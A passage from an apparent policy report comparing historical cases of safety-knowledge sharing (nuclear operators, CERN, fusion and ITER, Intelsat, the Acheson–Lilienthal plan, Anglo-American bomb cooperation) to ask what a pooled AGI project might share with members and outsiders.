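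In July 2026 Hecker described military and technical cooperation between the two countries on nuclear matters as "essentially nonexistent". NTI (2026), an American non-profit, reports that competition between the countries has derailed official engagement on nuclear security. American and Chinese experts still meet unofficially, and have done so several times since 2018. On 28 and 29 July, at a meeting NTI organised with two Chinese bodies at the training centre outside Beijing, they discussed the use of AI in nuclear security, the protection of new kinds of reactor, and international rules against attacking nuclear sites. The experts can exchange ideas and stay in touch, but they can't authorise anyone to share a device.

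### A warning that never reached Three Mile Island

Electricity companies that run reactors are a different test case because, although separate, they had few secrets to protect from each other. They still failed for a long time to share what they knew.

On 24 September 1977, the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio lost the flow of water that carries heat away from its reactor. Pressure rose and a relief valve opened as designed, but then it stuck open and let cooling water escape. As the pressure fell, steam formed and pushed water up into the tank where the operators measured its level, so the reactor appeared to have plenty of water while it was losing it. The operators reduced the flow from the emergency pumps. After about 20 minutes they worked out what was wrong and closed a second valve behind the first. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and no serious damage followed.

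Eighteen months later, on 28 March 1979, almost the same sequence began at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. This time the reactor was near full power. The operators also cut back the emergency water, the valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half the reactor core melted. Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse in 1977, later defended the Pennsylvania crew and blamed their training in the title of his account, *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*.

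One manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, had supplied both reactors. One of its engineers realised that the Davis-Besse event could have damaged the core if the plant had been at full power, and early in 1978 he proposed telling every customer to keep the emergency pumps running. The proposal got stuck between departments. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had also investigated the event but didn't warn other operators about the mistake with the pumps.

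Competition explains little of this. The owners of the two plants sold electricity in different states and did not compete for customers. Babcock & Wilcox did have competitors and might not have wanted to admit that its instructions were inadequate, but its internal delay looks more like neglect. As before Chernobyl, somebody understood the danger, but nobody was responsible for making sure every control room heard about it and changed its procedures.

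### Operators who inspect each other

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that obeying government regulations wouldn't make plants safe, and that the industry must also "set and police its own standards of excellence". In December 1979 American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to do this.

INPO collects reports of equipment failures and mistakes from every American nuclear plant. Its staff look for problems that could happen elsewhere, work out the causes, and send the lessons to the other plants. For the most serious events they add recommendations, and each plant has to explain how it has dealt with them. This step was missing after Davis-Besse, when at least one engineer knew the right advice but no operator had to act on it.

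INPO also reviews each plant about every two years. A team that includes staff from other companies spends around two weeks there, watching people work and checking whether the plant has acted on earlier recommendations. INPO then grades the plant from 1 to 5 and discusses the grades with the chief executives of all its member companies, so the head of a badly run plant has to face colleagues who know it is badly run. The industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums. The visiting engineers probably take a good deal of tacit knowledge back to their own companies, because they see how another crew handles the same equipment.

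INPO doesn't publish the grades or the detailed reports, so people who live near a plant can't read the industry's assessment of it. INPO reasons that staff will speak more openly if their words won't appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. A campaign group sued to make the NRC release INPO reports that it held. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could keep them secret, because INPO had handed them over voluntarily and didn't normally make such information public.

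Operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in May 1989, three years after Chernobyl. It has regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo. Members send WANO reports of events, which it passes on to the others, and teams from several countries review each plant in confidence. Soviet and Western operators began visiting each other's reactors while their governments still had nuclear weapons aimed at each other. WANO is the best evidence here that organisations can keep sharing safety knowledge across a deep political divide without merging. Sharing was easier in this case because nobody needed to reveal anything about weapons.

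American reactors became much more reliable after 1979. They produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 90% by 2002. Unplanned automatic shutdowns, which often indicate a fault or a mistake, fell from about seven a year at a typical reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the end of the 1990s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but we can't tell how much. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and companies closed some of their worst plants. Every American operator joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with.

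In March 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant privately for years without getting its owner to fix it. After the shutdown, INPO's president sent the owner's board a scathing letter, and the owner's two most senior executives soon left. Pressure from the rest of the industry evidently had some effect, but it worked much better once the regulator had closed the plant.

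Both associations have also missed serious problems. In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant whose warning had gone astray in 1977, discovered that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin metal lining to hold back the pressure. Neither INPO's reviewers nor the government's inspectors had noticed. Later that year the Japanese company TEPCO, a WANO member, admitted that it had falsified safety records at several reactors over many years. A confidential exchange lets members report problems safely, but it can't make them report problems they have decided to hide.

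### Why the operators cooperate

Reactor operators may share safety knowledge because they have unusually little reason not to. When INPO began, most American electricity companies were local monopolies with state-regulated prices. A company in Ohio could help one in Pennsylvania avoid a shutdown without losing customers, so the loss from sharing in the earlier inequality was close to zero.

A serious accident at one nuclear company also hurts the others. After Three Mile Island, the NRC stopped issuing operating licences for most of a year, and companies nationwide had to pay for new equipment and training. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, Germany permanently closed eight reactors. In *Hostages of Each Other*, a 1994 book about INPO, the political scientist Joseph Rees argued that this shared danger led companies to accept criticism from their peers.

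A later change in the law lets us test the first explanation. Around 2000, many American states opened their electricity markets to competition, and about half the country's reactors passed from regulated companies to owners that sold power at market prices. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, the economist Catherine Hausman (2014) compared these reactors with those that stayed under regulated owners. She found no sign that safety had got worse, as some people had expected, and on some measures it seemed to improve. INPO kept collecting reports and reviewing plants throughout. Weak competition may have helped the companies start sharing, but it doesn't seem to have been necessary for them to continue.

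However, Hausman measured safety, not how openly the companies reported to each other. The companies also didn't compete very closely. Reactors are cheap to run once built, so they usually sell all the power they can produce, and one owner gains little from a small problem at another's plant. If an AI company had an embarrassing failure, a competitor might win its customers within days.

Reactor operators also buy their technology from somebody else. Staff who visit another plant see equipment that its maker will sell to anyone, and the plant's owner doesn't depend on keeping the design secret. A frontier developer designs its model as well as running it, so it resembles a reactor maker like Babcock & Wilcox at least as much as an electricity company. A visiting engineer from a competitor could see things worth copying almost anywhere. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI admitted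 in 2026 avoid part of this problem because they don't build frontier models. But only a few of them work inside each company, and no AI company has to show them that it has acted on a lesson from a competitor.

The common danger is easier to find in AI. If one company's model caused a catastrophe, governments might restrict all of them, and the catastrophe could also harm the companies directly. Developers therefore have a reason to share warnings about the worst risks even while they compete, but much less reason to report smaller failures. INPO relies on reports of smaller failures because events like the one at Davis-Besse in 1977 look minor until someone works out what would have happened at full power.

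## Whether countries pool technologies that bring power

Reactor operators share safety knowledge partly because they lose little by it, and the same may be true of countries that do science together. CERN publishes its findings, and people who want a "CERN for AI" often hope that joint ownership would make AI development similarly open. But governments may have agreed to own CERN jointly only because they didn't expect its findings to give anyone a military or commercial advantage. If so, an AGI project could copy CERN's structure and still keep most of its findings secret.

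Comparing projects that offered countries different degrees of commercial or military advantage helps separate these explanations. Particle physics offered almost none, fusion power and communications satellites offered more, and the atomic bomb offered the most.

### Particle physics at CERN

Twelve European countries founded CERN in 1954 to build particle accelerators that few of them could have afforded alone. CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) limits the laboratory to research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character" and closely related work. CERN may not do military work, and it has to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. Its staff may not take instructions from any government.

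CERN's member states promised much less openness about their own knowledge than about the laboratory's discoveries. They agreed to help people and scientific information move between countries, but each can withhold anything it considers would harm its security if disclosed, including what its weapons scientists know. An AI project on the same terms would publish its own safety research, but a member's intelligence agency could keep quiet about a flaw it had found.

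Teams inside CERN still compete. ATLAS and CMS, each with several thousand scientists, built different detectors at the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's largest machine, to look for the same things. While searching for a particle called the Higgs boson, they used the same proton beams but kept their unfinished analyses from each other. They announced the discovery on the same day in July 2012 and combined their measurements only later. Keeping the teams apart was useful because knowing each other's results could have led both to make the same mistake. A single AGI project could also have two teams test a model separately before comparing results.

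Particle physicists have also been quick to report failures. In September 2008, nine days after the LHC started, a faulty electrical connection released tonnes of helium into the tunnel and damaged dozens of magnets. CERN published a technical account within a month. Under its safety rules, the director-general has three working days to decide whether an accident counts as major, and the investigators then have ten days to report possible causes.

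In 2007 a support inside a magnet built by Fermilab, an American laboratory, broke during a test at CERN. Fermilab was CERN's main competitor in the search for the Higgs boson, but its director soon wrote publicly that its engineers had overlooked a simple balance of forces and that four reviews had missed the error. The two laboratories had different owners, so a common employer can't explain this frankness. Low commercial stakes and a habit of publishing are more likely reasons. A report on a broken magnet support is also no use to an attacker, unlike one on the broken filter.

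Politics disrupted cooperation even on research with so little strategic value. Russia was an observer at CERN but never a member, and about 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes worked there before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. CERN suspended Russia's observer status two weeks after the invasion. In December 2023 the member governments decided not to renew the cooperation agreement, which ended on 30 November 2024, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024). About 90 scientists found posts at institutes in Europe or the United States and could stay. Roughly 100 doctoral students had to leave but kept access to CERN's data for a year so they could finish their theses.

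Anyone in Russia can still read CERN's papers. Russian institutes mainly lost the tacit knowledge that comes from running the experiments, and CERN lost some of the Russian institutes' know-how. The ATLAS team spent the last months moving Russian tasks and know-how to other institutes. CERN also had to replace 2.3 million Swiss francs a year in funding for running experiments, as well as 50 million francs' worth of equipment for upgrades.

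The break was only partial, because CERN kept its separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR), an international organisation near Moscow to which several hundred of the 1,000 scientists belonged. CERN allows no new joint projects or participants, however. Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian member of ATLAS, objects that JINR works with at least 78 Russian institutes under sanctions for their links to the military. Others at CERN see JINR as the last open channel.

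### Fusion in 1958

In 1958 some of CERN's managers tried to pool European research on nuclear fusion as well. This is the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because the institution and the governments were the same but the technology was far more valuable. *Fusion Divided* (2024) traces the history of the attempt through archived official papers and private letters.

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei and releases energy, as happens in the sun and in a hydrogen bomb. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union studied it in secret in the early 1950s, mainly for weapons. In 1958 they declassified much of their work on controlling fusion for electricity, ahead of a United Nations conference in Geneva that September. Their scientists then learned that they had been duplicating one another's work. All three countries were using magnets to hold a very hot gas, called plasma, and none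 could keep it stable. Because they had kept their failures secret as well as their ideas, each country had to discover the instability for itself.

John Adams, who led the construction of CERN's main accelerator, wanted Europeans to plan their next steps together. CERN's director-general, Cornelis Bakker, hoped plasma research would keep good engineers at the laboratory once the accelerator was finished. They found a well-funded partner in Euratom, the nuclear energy community that France, West Germany, Italy and the Benelux countries had just formed. France and Italy, which were well behind the three leaders in fusion, supported a joint effort.

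Britain was the only CERN member among the leaders. At a CERN Council meeting on 20 June 1958, the states outside Euratom blocked a joint study with Euratom, and the British delegation spent the following week arguing for something weaker. H. L. Verry, a British adviser, privately admitted that this could look like "sabotage" of French and Italian interests. On 27 June the Council approved a study group that could review the field and make recommendations but not do research, and Euratom could send only observers.

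On 3 July Britain and the United States signed a defence agreement that restored their cooperation on nuclear weapons. *Fusion Divided* concludes that Britain resisted mainly to protect its privileged position as America's nuclear partner, and to avoid sharing too much expertise useful for both weapons and power stations. In 1959 the study group recommended against a joint laboratory. Britain built its own fusion laboratory at Culham, near Oxford, with Adams as its first director.

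Other objections had nothing to do with rivalry. Patrick Blackett, a British physicist, thought fusion was outside CERN's remit and might lead to disputes over patents. The German physicist Werner Heisenberg pointed out that CERN would need an expensive new machine. The Scandinavians feared fusion would take money from particle physics, and several countries disliked working with Euratom on anything. Keeping several laboratories also made scientific sense, since nobody knew which design would work. National advantage was probably the largest obstacle, but this case can't show that it would have been enough by itself to prevent collaboration.

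Two methods of fusion research offer a clearer comparison. One holds the plasma with magnets, while the other uses lasers or particle beams to squeeze a small amount of fuel, which is much closer to the physics of a hydrogen bomb. Over the following decades, governments increasingly exchanged research on the magnetic method but kept the other secret. Both methods could lead to a power station, so the most obvious explanation for the difference in secrecy is their difference in military value.

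The rivals still exchanged some information through the study group, which became an informal network that met ten times before it broke up in 1964. About 250 people attended at least once. They swapped progress reports so that each laboratory could plan its work knowing what the others were doing. Adams described the network as "more or less a private club with no offices, no officers and no funds". The exchange didn't require anyone to give up a lead, and it resembles what AI companies do now when they publish research and exchange test methods.

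Britain changed its mind after about ten years. By 1970 its atomic energy authority thought closer collaboration was becoming important, because the next experiments needed very large equipment. Britain joined the European Community in 1973, and Culham later became the site of the Joint European Torus, a shared fusion machine. By then the cost of working alone had risen, and commercial fusion still looked distant. AI has been different so far, because expected profits have risen along with the cost of training frontier models.

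### ITER, an experiment that members build in pieces

The largest fusion collaboration today is ITER, an experimental reactor under construction in southern France. It grew out of a 1985 summit between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. The members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. Europe is responsible for 45.6% of the construction costs and the other six for 9.1% each, but ITER reports that they deliver nine-tenths of their contributions as finished parts or buildings instead of money.

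Members chose this arrangement so that their own industries would learn to build fusion reactors. For example, one factory could have made all nine sections of the reactor's vacuum vessel, a hollow steel ring that will contain the plasma, but South Korea made four and Europe made five. The last European section reached the site on 2 October 2026, 16 years after Europe's work on them began. Marc Lachaise, head of the EU's fusion agency, said his team had used lessons from its Korean colleagues, according to OKDIARIO's *Europa tardó 16 años en fabricar su parte de la cámara* (2026). Welders in Italy and South Korea had good reason to share what they knew, because the sections had to fit together.

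ITER's rules on intellectual property go further than CERN's promise to publish. They cover inventions made during the project and "background" property, meaning technology that a contractor already owned and needs for the work. For publicly funded fusion research, members grant each other free, irrevocable licences to this property. Commercial users may have to negotiate terms. The EU's agency, Fusion for Energy, writes this duty into its contracts, so a private supplier may have to let other members use its older technology.

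These licences continue even after a member withdraws, under the annex reproduced in the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006* (2006). This protects countries from losing access to what others contributed, but it protects contributors less, because they can't take their technology back if their partners become competitors. An AI developer with the best safeguard might therefore hesitate to join on ITER's terms, although developers with poor safeguards would have strong reasons to join.

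Dividing the work among members also has drawbacks. Managers can't simply give a part to the best supplier, because each member expects its share of the manufacturing, and a defect in one country's part can delay everyone else. Tests in late 2021 found a leak in the shield that protects the magnets from heat. Engineers traced it to cracks up to 2.2 millimetres deep, decided to replace about 23 kilometres of cooling pipe, and removed one section that had already been installed. Science|Business has put the project's budget at 35 to 40 billion euros. Sözcü's *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor* (2026) estimates that the latest delay added about 5 billion euros to the cost.

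| Milestone | Earlier plan | Current plan |
|---|---|---|
| First experiments with plasma | 2025 | 2034 |
| Magnets at full energy | 2033 | 2036 |
| Experiments with the fuel for a power station | 2035 | 2039 |

Assembly of the ITER fusion reactor has recently sped up. Workers lowered the sixth of nine sections into place on 28 July 2026, almost half a year early, and expect to install the last in mid-2027, according to 24tv.ua's *Ключову деталь термоядерного реактора ITER збирали 16 років, але тепер вона прибула*.

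It is hard to say how much of the delay comes from having seven members, because nobody has built a machine like this before and national projects also run late. The National Ignition Facility, a giant laser that the United States built for fusion and weapons research, opened years behind schedule at several times its original price. Still, an AGI project that divided its work to satisfy members would probably be slower than a company. Supporters who want to slow AI down might welcome that, as long as nobody outside the project could overtake it.

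ITER has no such protection. By February 2026 the world had 66 private fusion projects, 35 of them in the United States, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Fusion nucléaire* (2026). ITER's members share the experiment, but they also run their own programmes and expect to design their own power stations afterwards, over which they plan to compete. This makes ITER closer to a joint safety laboratory than to a single AGI project.

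ITER has kept Russia as a member since the invasion of Ukraine. Its rules do not allow members to expel one another, and the project needs parts that Russia makes, including plasma-heating devices and one of the large magnet coils, as Digi24's *Moscova rămâne în proiectul ITER, în ciuda sancțiunilor europene* explains. European sanctions exempt ITER. In June 2026 the project signed a new agreement with Russia's Kurchatov Institute to exchange scientific information and train young researchers.

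CERN ended most of its work with Russia under the same political pressure. The scientific stakes were similar, but CERN could wait for an agreement with a non-member to expire and then redistribute the tasks. To do the same, ITER would have had to break its treaty and find another source of essential parts. Members of an AGI project might also keep talking during a crisis if each supplied something the others couldn't quickly replace, such as chips or power. However, a government that expected a conflict might refuse to depend on the others that much.

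### Intelsat and what the United States kept

Communications satellites were valuable as soon as they worked, because they carried telephone calls and television across oceans and armies could use them to communicate with remote places. In 1964 the United States and a group of mostly allied countries founded Intelsat to jointly own and run a worldwide satellite network. MacAskill has used Intelsat as a model for an AGI project.

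The United States was several years ahead in this technology and could have left the market to an American company. It chose joint ownership partly to win influence in developing countries during the Cold War. A worldwide network also needed ground stations in many countries, and a shared system gave governments less reason to pay for their own. This is like the deal in Stafford and Trager's model, where a leader shares to keep others out of the race.

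Comsat, a private company created under an act of Congress, represented the United States and managed the network. It began with just over 60% of the votes. The most important decisions needed its votes plus another 12.5%, so Comsat could block any of them but needed the support of a few partners to pass them. European governments complained that it steered work to American aerospace firms. After long negotiations, permanent agreements signed in 1971 reduced the American share to 40%, and Comsat gradually gave up managing the system. The other members gained power as their use of the network grew.

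Intelsat spread some kinds of technology much more widely than others.

| Technology | Who had it | Danger in sharing it |
|---|---|---|
| Ground stations | Member countries, and by 1979 also the Soviet Union, Cuba and Romania | Could improve military communications |
| Satellites | Intelsat owned them jointly, and mostly American firms led their construction | Could help a competitor build a rival network |
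| Rockets and launch sites | The United States launched every Intelsat satellite until 1983 | Could help a country build long-range missiles |

Engineers from the United States and Britain taught other countries how to build and run ground stations. Their seminars covered how to correct interference, how to train staff, and which books to keep at the station. Everybody gained, because the network earned money only if the stations worked, and a badly adjusted station could disturb other countries' signals. But the early seminars were lectures, and many operators were frustrated that they couldn't ask about their own equipment. When new satellites around 1980 required every station to refit its antennas, the teaching had to become more interactive, because the written instructions that had been enough for a standard station weren't enough for adapting an old one.

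The United States was far more careful with rockets, the most sensitive technology, which it withheld from its partners. In the 1970s it agreed to launch Symphonie, a French and German communications satellite, only if its owners agreed not to use it to compete commercially with Intelsat. That condition helped persuade Europe to develop its own rocket, Ariane, which launched an Intelsat satellite in 1983.

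Intelsat is good evidence that countries can share ownership of something valuable and the profits from it, but weaker evidence that they would share the knowledge behind it. A member could run a ground station for years without learning how to build a satellite or a rocket. An AGI project could similarly let members use its models, and teach members to use them safely, while keeping the weights and training methods in one country. Giving members this access would still be riskier than sharing ground stations, because competitors can train their own models on the outputs of someone else's.

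### The plan to pool the atomic bomb

The Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946 is the earliest full version of the argument for putting one international project in charge of a dangerous technology. That January, the US government had asked a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, how the world could control atomic energy. The committee relied on a panel of consultants led by David Lilienthal, and Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, did much of the panel's thinking.

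The panel first considered a simpler plan, in which countries would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check on them. It rejected this plan because a plant that produces fuel for power stations can also produce material for bombs. If countries ran such plants themselves, each would worry about what its rivals might do with theirs and would want more of its own as a precaution. Inspectors would have to prove that a legal plant had an illegal purpose, and they would need to know as much as the engineers they were watching. The panel doubted that talented scientists would want to spend their careers policing others.

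The panel therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and run every plant capable of making bomb material. Countries could still do less dangerous work under licence, such as producing radioactive isotopes for medicine. Cheating would be easier to recognise because any country mining uranium itself would be breaking the rules, whatever it said the uranium was for.

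The Authority would also do its own research, including on atomic explosives. The panel reasoned that people can't look for a danger they don't know about, and that scientists working at the frontier would be the first to notice a new one. Interesting work would also attract better staff than inspection alone. Supporters of a single AGI project similarly argue that the people best able to recognise a dangerous model are those who build such models. The Authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that if one country seized the plants on its territory, the others would still have some.

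The United States would share its knowledge in stages, first revealing enough theory for other governments to judge the plan, then handing over its practical know-how as the Authority took charge of each activity. Brundage's plan for AI companies similarly leaves the most sensitive work until last. Under both plans, the partners have to trust a leader that keeps its main advantage until near the end.

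President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch added that countries that broke the rules must be punished swiftly, and that none could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working.

Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and then work out how to enforce the ban. He also proposed a committee for exchanging scientific information. The Soviet Union was therefore willing to discuss sharing knowledge, at least in public, but not to put its mines and plants under foreign control.

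The Soviet Union had several reasons to refuse Baruch's terms. During the transition, only the United States would have atomic bombs and experience in making them. America's friends had a majority in the United Nations and would probably have had one in the Authority, so the Soviet Union would have been outvoted without a veto. International staff working at Soviet mines and factories would also have learned a great deal about a very secretive country. And the knowledge the Americans were offering was worth less than they supposed, because Klaus Fuchs and other spies had already given the Soviets much of it.

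On 25 December 1946 Soviet scientists started their first reactor. A few days later, the UN's atomic energy commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan couldn't work without Soviet consent, and it was never adopted. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

Scholars disagree about whether better terms could have produced a deal. Hatz describes two explanations in the research on AI and nuclear history. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and warn that rivals will not see such an offer as fair. Zaidi and Dafoe list more causes, including growing Cold War tension, concerns about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American political manoeuvring. They also stress that between 1944 and 1951 powerful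 people seriously considered giving up national control of the bomb, an idea that would normally have seemed naive. On their account, the outcome depended more on events and choices that could have gone differently.

A third reading is that no offer would have been enough. The historian David Holloway argues in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that Stalin would still have wanted his own bomb even if the Americans had told him about theirs earlier. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech, and he was unlikely to let foreigners inspect it.

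The evidence best fits this reading for the plan as a whole. Removing Baruch's rule on the veto would have made the plan less insulting, but one side would still have had to give up its protection first. Either the Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and plants while the United States kept its bombs, or the United States would have had to destroy its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. A smaller agreement, perhaps limited to exchanging scientific information, might have had a better chance. Neither side tried very hard to find one, and in August 1946 Congress passed a law that stopped the United States from sharing atomic secrets even with Britain.

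Leading and lagging countries would face a similar problem in a merger of AGI projects. If an American-led coalition invited China to join later, China would have to stop its own frontier training and open its data centres to inspection while the coalition kept the most capable models. MacAskill's shutdown switches and divided weights might reassure a founding member, but a country that hadn't yet joined would control neither. Goldstein and Salib's joint laboratory would avoid part of this problem by including China from the start, but both governments would still have to decide what to do with their existing models.

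Boudreaux and colleagues compare the failure of 1946 with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which the two superpowers supported once each could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what a stable balance would look like. But even the 1968 treaty left both superpowers with separate weapons programmes, and most of what their scientists knew stayed secret.

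## What a pool would share with countries outside it

Most detailed plans for an AGI project, including MacAskill's, begin with the United States and its allies. Most of the world, probably including the country most able to build a competing system, would be outside the project for at least the first few years.

Outsiders already learn something from the separate companies. Anyone can read the safety research they publish, and companies that sell models abroad have foreign customers who complain when something breaks. A coalition would have fewer commercial rivals, so it could publish more. But governments would own it, and a government may keep a finding secret even if no company would lose money by its release. Britain's part in the atomic bomb project is a useful test, because the United States admitted Britain as a partner in 1943 and shut it out three years later.

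### Britain inside and outside the bomb project

Britain was ahead at first. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that an atomic bomb would need roughly a kilogram of uranium-235, where others had assumed tonnes of uranium. The real figure was higher, but a bomb now looked practical. A British committee said so in July 1941, and its report did a lot to persuade the Americans to hurry. That October President Roosevelt suggested coordinating the two programmes or even running them jointly. The British were slow to respond, partly because they doubted American security and thought they had the lead.

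Britain lost its advantage within a year. In July 1942 John Anderson, the minister responsible, warned Churchill that Britain's early work on the atomic bomb was a "dwindling asset" and that the country should agree to a merger while it still had something to offer. By January 1943 the Americans were sending Britain only what it could use during the war, which excluded most of what it wanted to know.

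Churchill and Roosevelt restored the exchange on 19 August 1943 with the secret Quebec Agreement. Neither country would use the bomb against the other, and each needed the other's consent to use it against anyone else or tell a third country about it. Scientists working on the same problem could tell each other everything, but officials would decide case by case what Britain needed to know about the large plants. Churchill even let the American president decide what commercial benefit Britain would get after the war.

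About two dozen scientists from the British mission went to Los Alamos, where they learned a great deal about designing a bomb but much less about the reactors that made plutonium. The agreement also restricted what Britain could tell its other allies. American officials were furious when Hans von Halban, who had worked on the Canadian part of the project, visited Paris in late 1944 and spoke to his former chief, Frédéric Joliot-Curie.

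In September 1944 Churchill and Roosevelt agreed to continue the partnership after the war, but Roosevelt died the following April and the American copy of the agreement went missing in the files. Senator Brien McMahon's committee wrote the Atomic Energy Act without seeing the Quebec Agreement. While the committee was drafting it, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and police arrested Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked there. The Act, which President Truman signed on 1 August 1946, ended nearly all exchanges with other countries, including Britain.

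Britain lost access to plant designs, American experience with reactors and the results of later bomb tests. It decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb. Its scientists reconstructed much of the design from what they remembered of Los Alamos, and tested the bomb in October 1952. The United States lost access to British research, and there was now a second Western weapons programme that it didn't control.

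The United States still needed uranium, and Britain had a claim to half the ore from the Belgian Congo. In January 1948 Britain gave up most of that ore for a time, along with its right to be consulted before the Americans used the bomb. In return, the United States agreed to exchange information in nine areas, including health and safety. So the two governments separated some safety knowledge from weapons knowledge, but only after Britain offered something in return.

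Some important knowledge was hard to separate in this way. Britain built two plutonium reactors at Windscale, in north-west England, with little American data on how graphite behaves in a reactor. Neutrons knock graphite's atoms out of place, and the graphite stores energy that it can later release as heat. The operators learned to release this energy under control by heating the graphite from time to time. In October 1957 one of the reactors caught fire during this procedure and spread radioactive iodine over the surrounding farmland. Better American data might have helped, but the British had known about stored energy for years, and their thermometers were in the wrong places to show the hottest parts of the reactor. The missing data were relevant to both safety and making plutonium, so officials who wanted to keep plutonium production secret had a reason to withhold safety information.

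Congress loosened the law for civilian reactors in 1954. In July 1958, nine months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, it allowed exchanges on weapon design with allies that had already made "substantial progress" on their own. Only Britain qualified. It had tested hydrogen bombs the year before, so it needed American help less than it had when the two countries' earlier exchange ended.

Canada or Japan could end up in Britain's position in an American-led AGI project. A treaty that Congress had approved would protect them better than a secret agreement between two leaders. But a treaty can't easily make the leading country explain its most valuable methods, and members who use a system without learning how it works have little they can build on alone if the partnership ends. Countries that never joined would have even less to bargain with.

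### What rivals could work on together

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, compare areas of safety research by what a country risks when it works on them with a rival. They consider four risks:

- The work might make AI more capable everywhere, including at dangerous tasks.
- It might improve the rival's position in particular.
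- It might expose secrets about something other than AI. To estimate how much damage an AI could do to a country's digital infrastructure, for instance, researchers may need to know where that infrastructure is weak.
- It might give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They then apply these to four areas in which countries already cooperate or experts have urged them to.

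| Area | Example | Main risks | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proving how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors learn about hardware and security systems, or a rival builds in a way to fake compliance | Easier |
| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | Countries push for standards that favour their own companies | Easier |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster for safety research | A partner uses it for other work or tampers with it | Harder |
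| Evaluations | Joint tests of what a model can do | Methods that bring out a model's best performance also improve it, and some tests need secret information | Harder |

Bucknall and colleagues reached this ranking by argument, without scoring the areas, and left the benefits for others to study. They don't rule out working together in the harder areas. Two countries could test models for false or biased answers without revealing much, even if they couldn't safely work together on tests of hacking ability.

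Countries can cooperate more easily on protocols and verification partly because little new knowledge passes between them. A protocol records what both sides already know, and verification confirms a claim that someone has already made. A Chinese developer wouldn't learn about a trick that gets past a filter from either one, although a common definition of an incident would make a warning easier to understand if someone sent it. Companies give up little by exchanging test methods, but between hostile states some of those tests are close to military secrets.

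American and Chinese researchers already collaborate on AI safety without waiting for their governments. In 2017 Chinese researchers overtook British ones as the most frequent foreign co-authors on American AI safety work, although most of that work has no foreign co-author. An American-led project that hired many of these researchers and cleared them for secret work would probably end some of these collaborations.

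RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) is more cautious and advises against most technical exchange. It gives the example of interpretability research, which has in a few cases given developers ideas for more efficient models. Such ideas would be especially useful to Chinese companies that can't buy the best chips. China's armed forces might also rely on AI sooner if it were safer. The commentary favors exchanges on risk-management protocols and incident reporting. The United States also has something to learn from China about incident reporting, since all three of China's AI regulations required some form of it at the time of writing.

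### What Britain and America could tell their partners

Even friendly governments don't tell each other everything. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposes a red, amber and green scheme for what the British and American AI safety institutes should send to the other institutes in their international network. Under this scheme, the two institutes should share information by default unless it includes a company's secrets or a leak could advance AI capabilities or threaten national security. They should keep such information from the network for now, though they might still tell one trusted ally. Thurnherr also worked on the study of rivals, so the two papers aren't fully independent.

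| Class | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Green ("No Brainers") | Definitions of an AI incident | They reveal no secrets and would make a later reporting system easier to set up |
| Amber ("Gray Area") | Detailed test methods, including ways to bring out dangerous abilities | More institutes could run the tests, but a leak could help someone misuse a model |
| Red ("High Trust") | Test results for a model that is not yet on sale | Competitors might get them, and the developer might stop cooperating |

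Test results move from red to amber once the model is on sale, so a partner country may not hear about a danger until its citizens can already use the model. Detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies are also red, because they would show thieves where to look, but a shorter version could go to the network. For the broken filter, the pool might tell Canada's institute that a certain type of filter has a serious weakness but withhold the phrasing that exploits it.

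A merger would change the answers to Thurnherr's two questions in opposite directions. No company inside a single project would lose sales when a partner learned of a flaw, so the commercial objection to sharing would mostly disappear. The security objection would probably get stronger, because the project would have the most capable models and governments would own it. Countries outside the project could gain from a merger if commercial fear is what keeps most reports in the red class, but they would lose if the fear of leaks matters more.

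### Once governments see a security matter

In 2026 the US government began to treat two kinds of AI knowledge as security matters.

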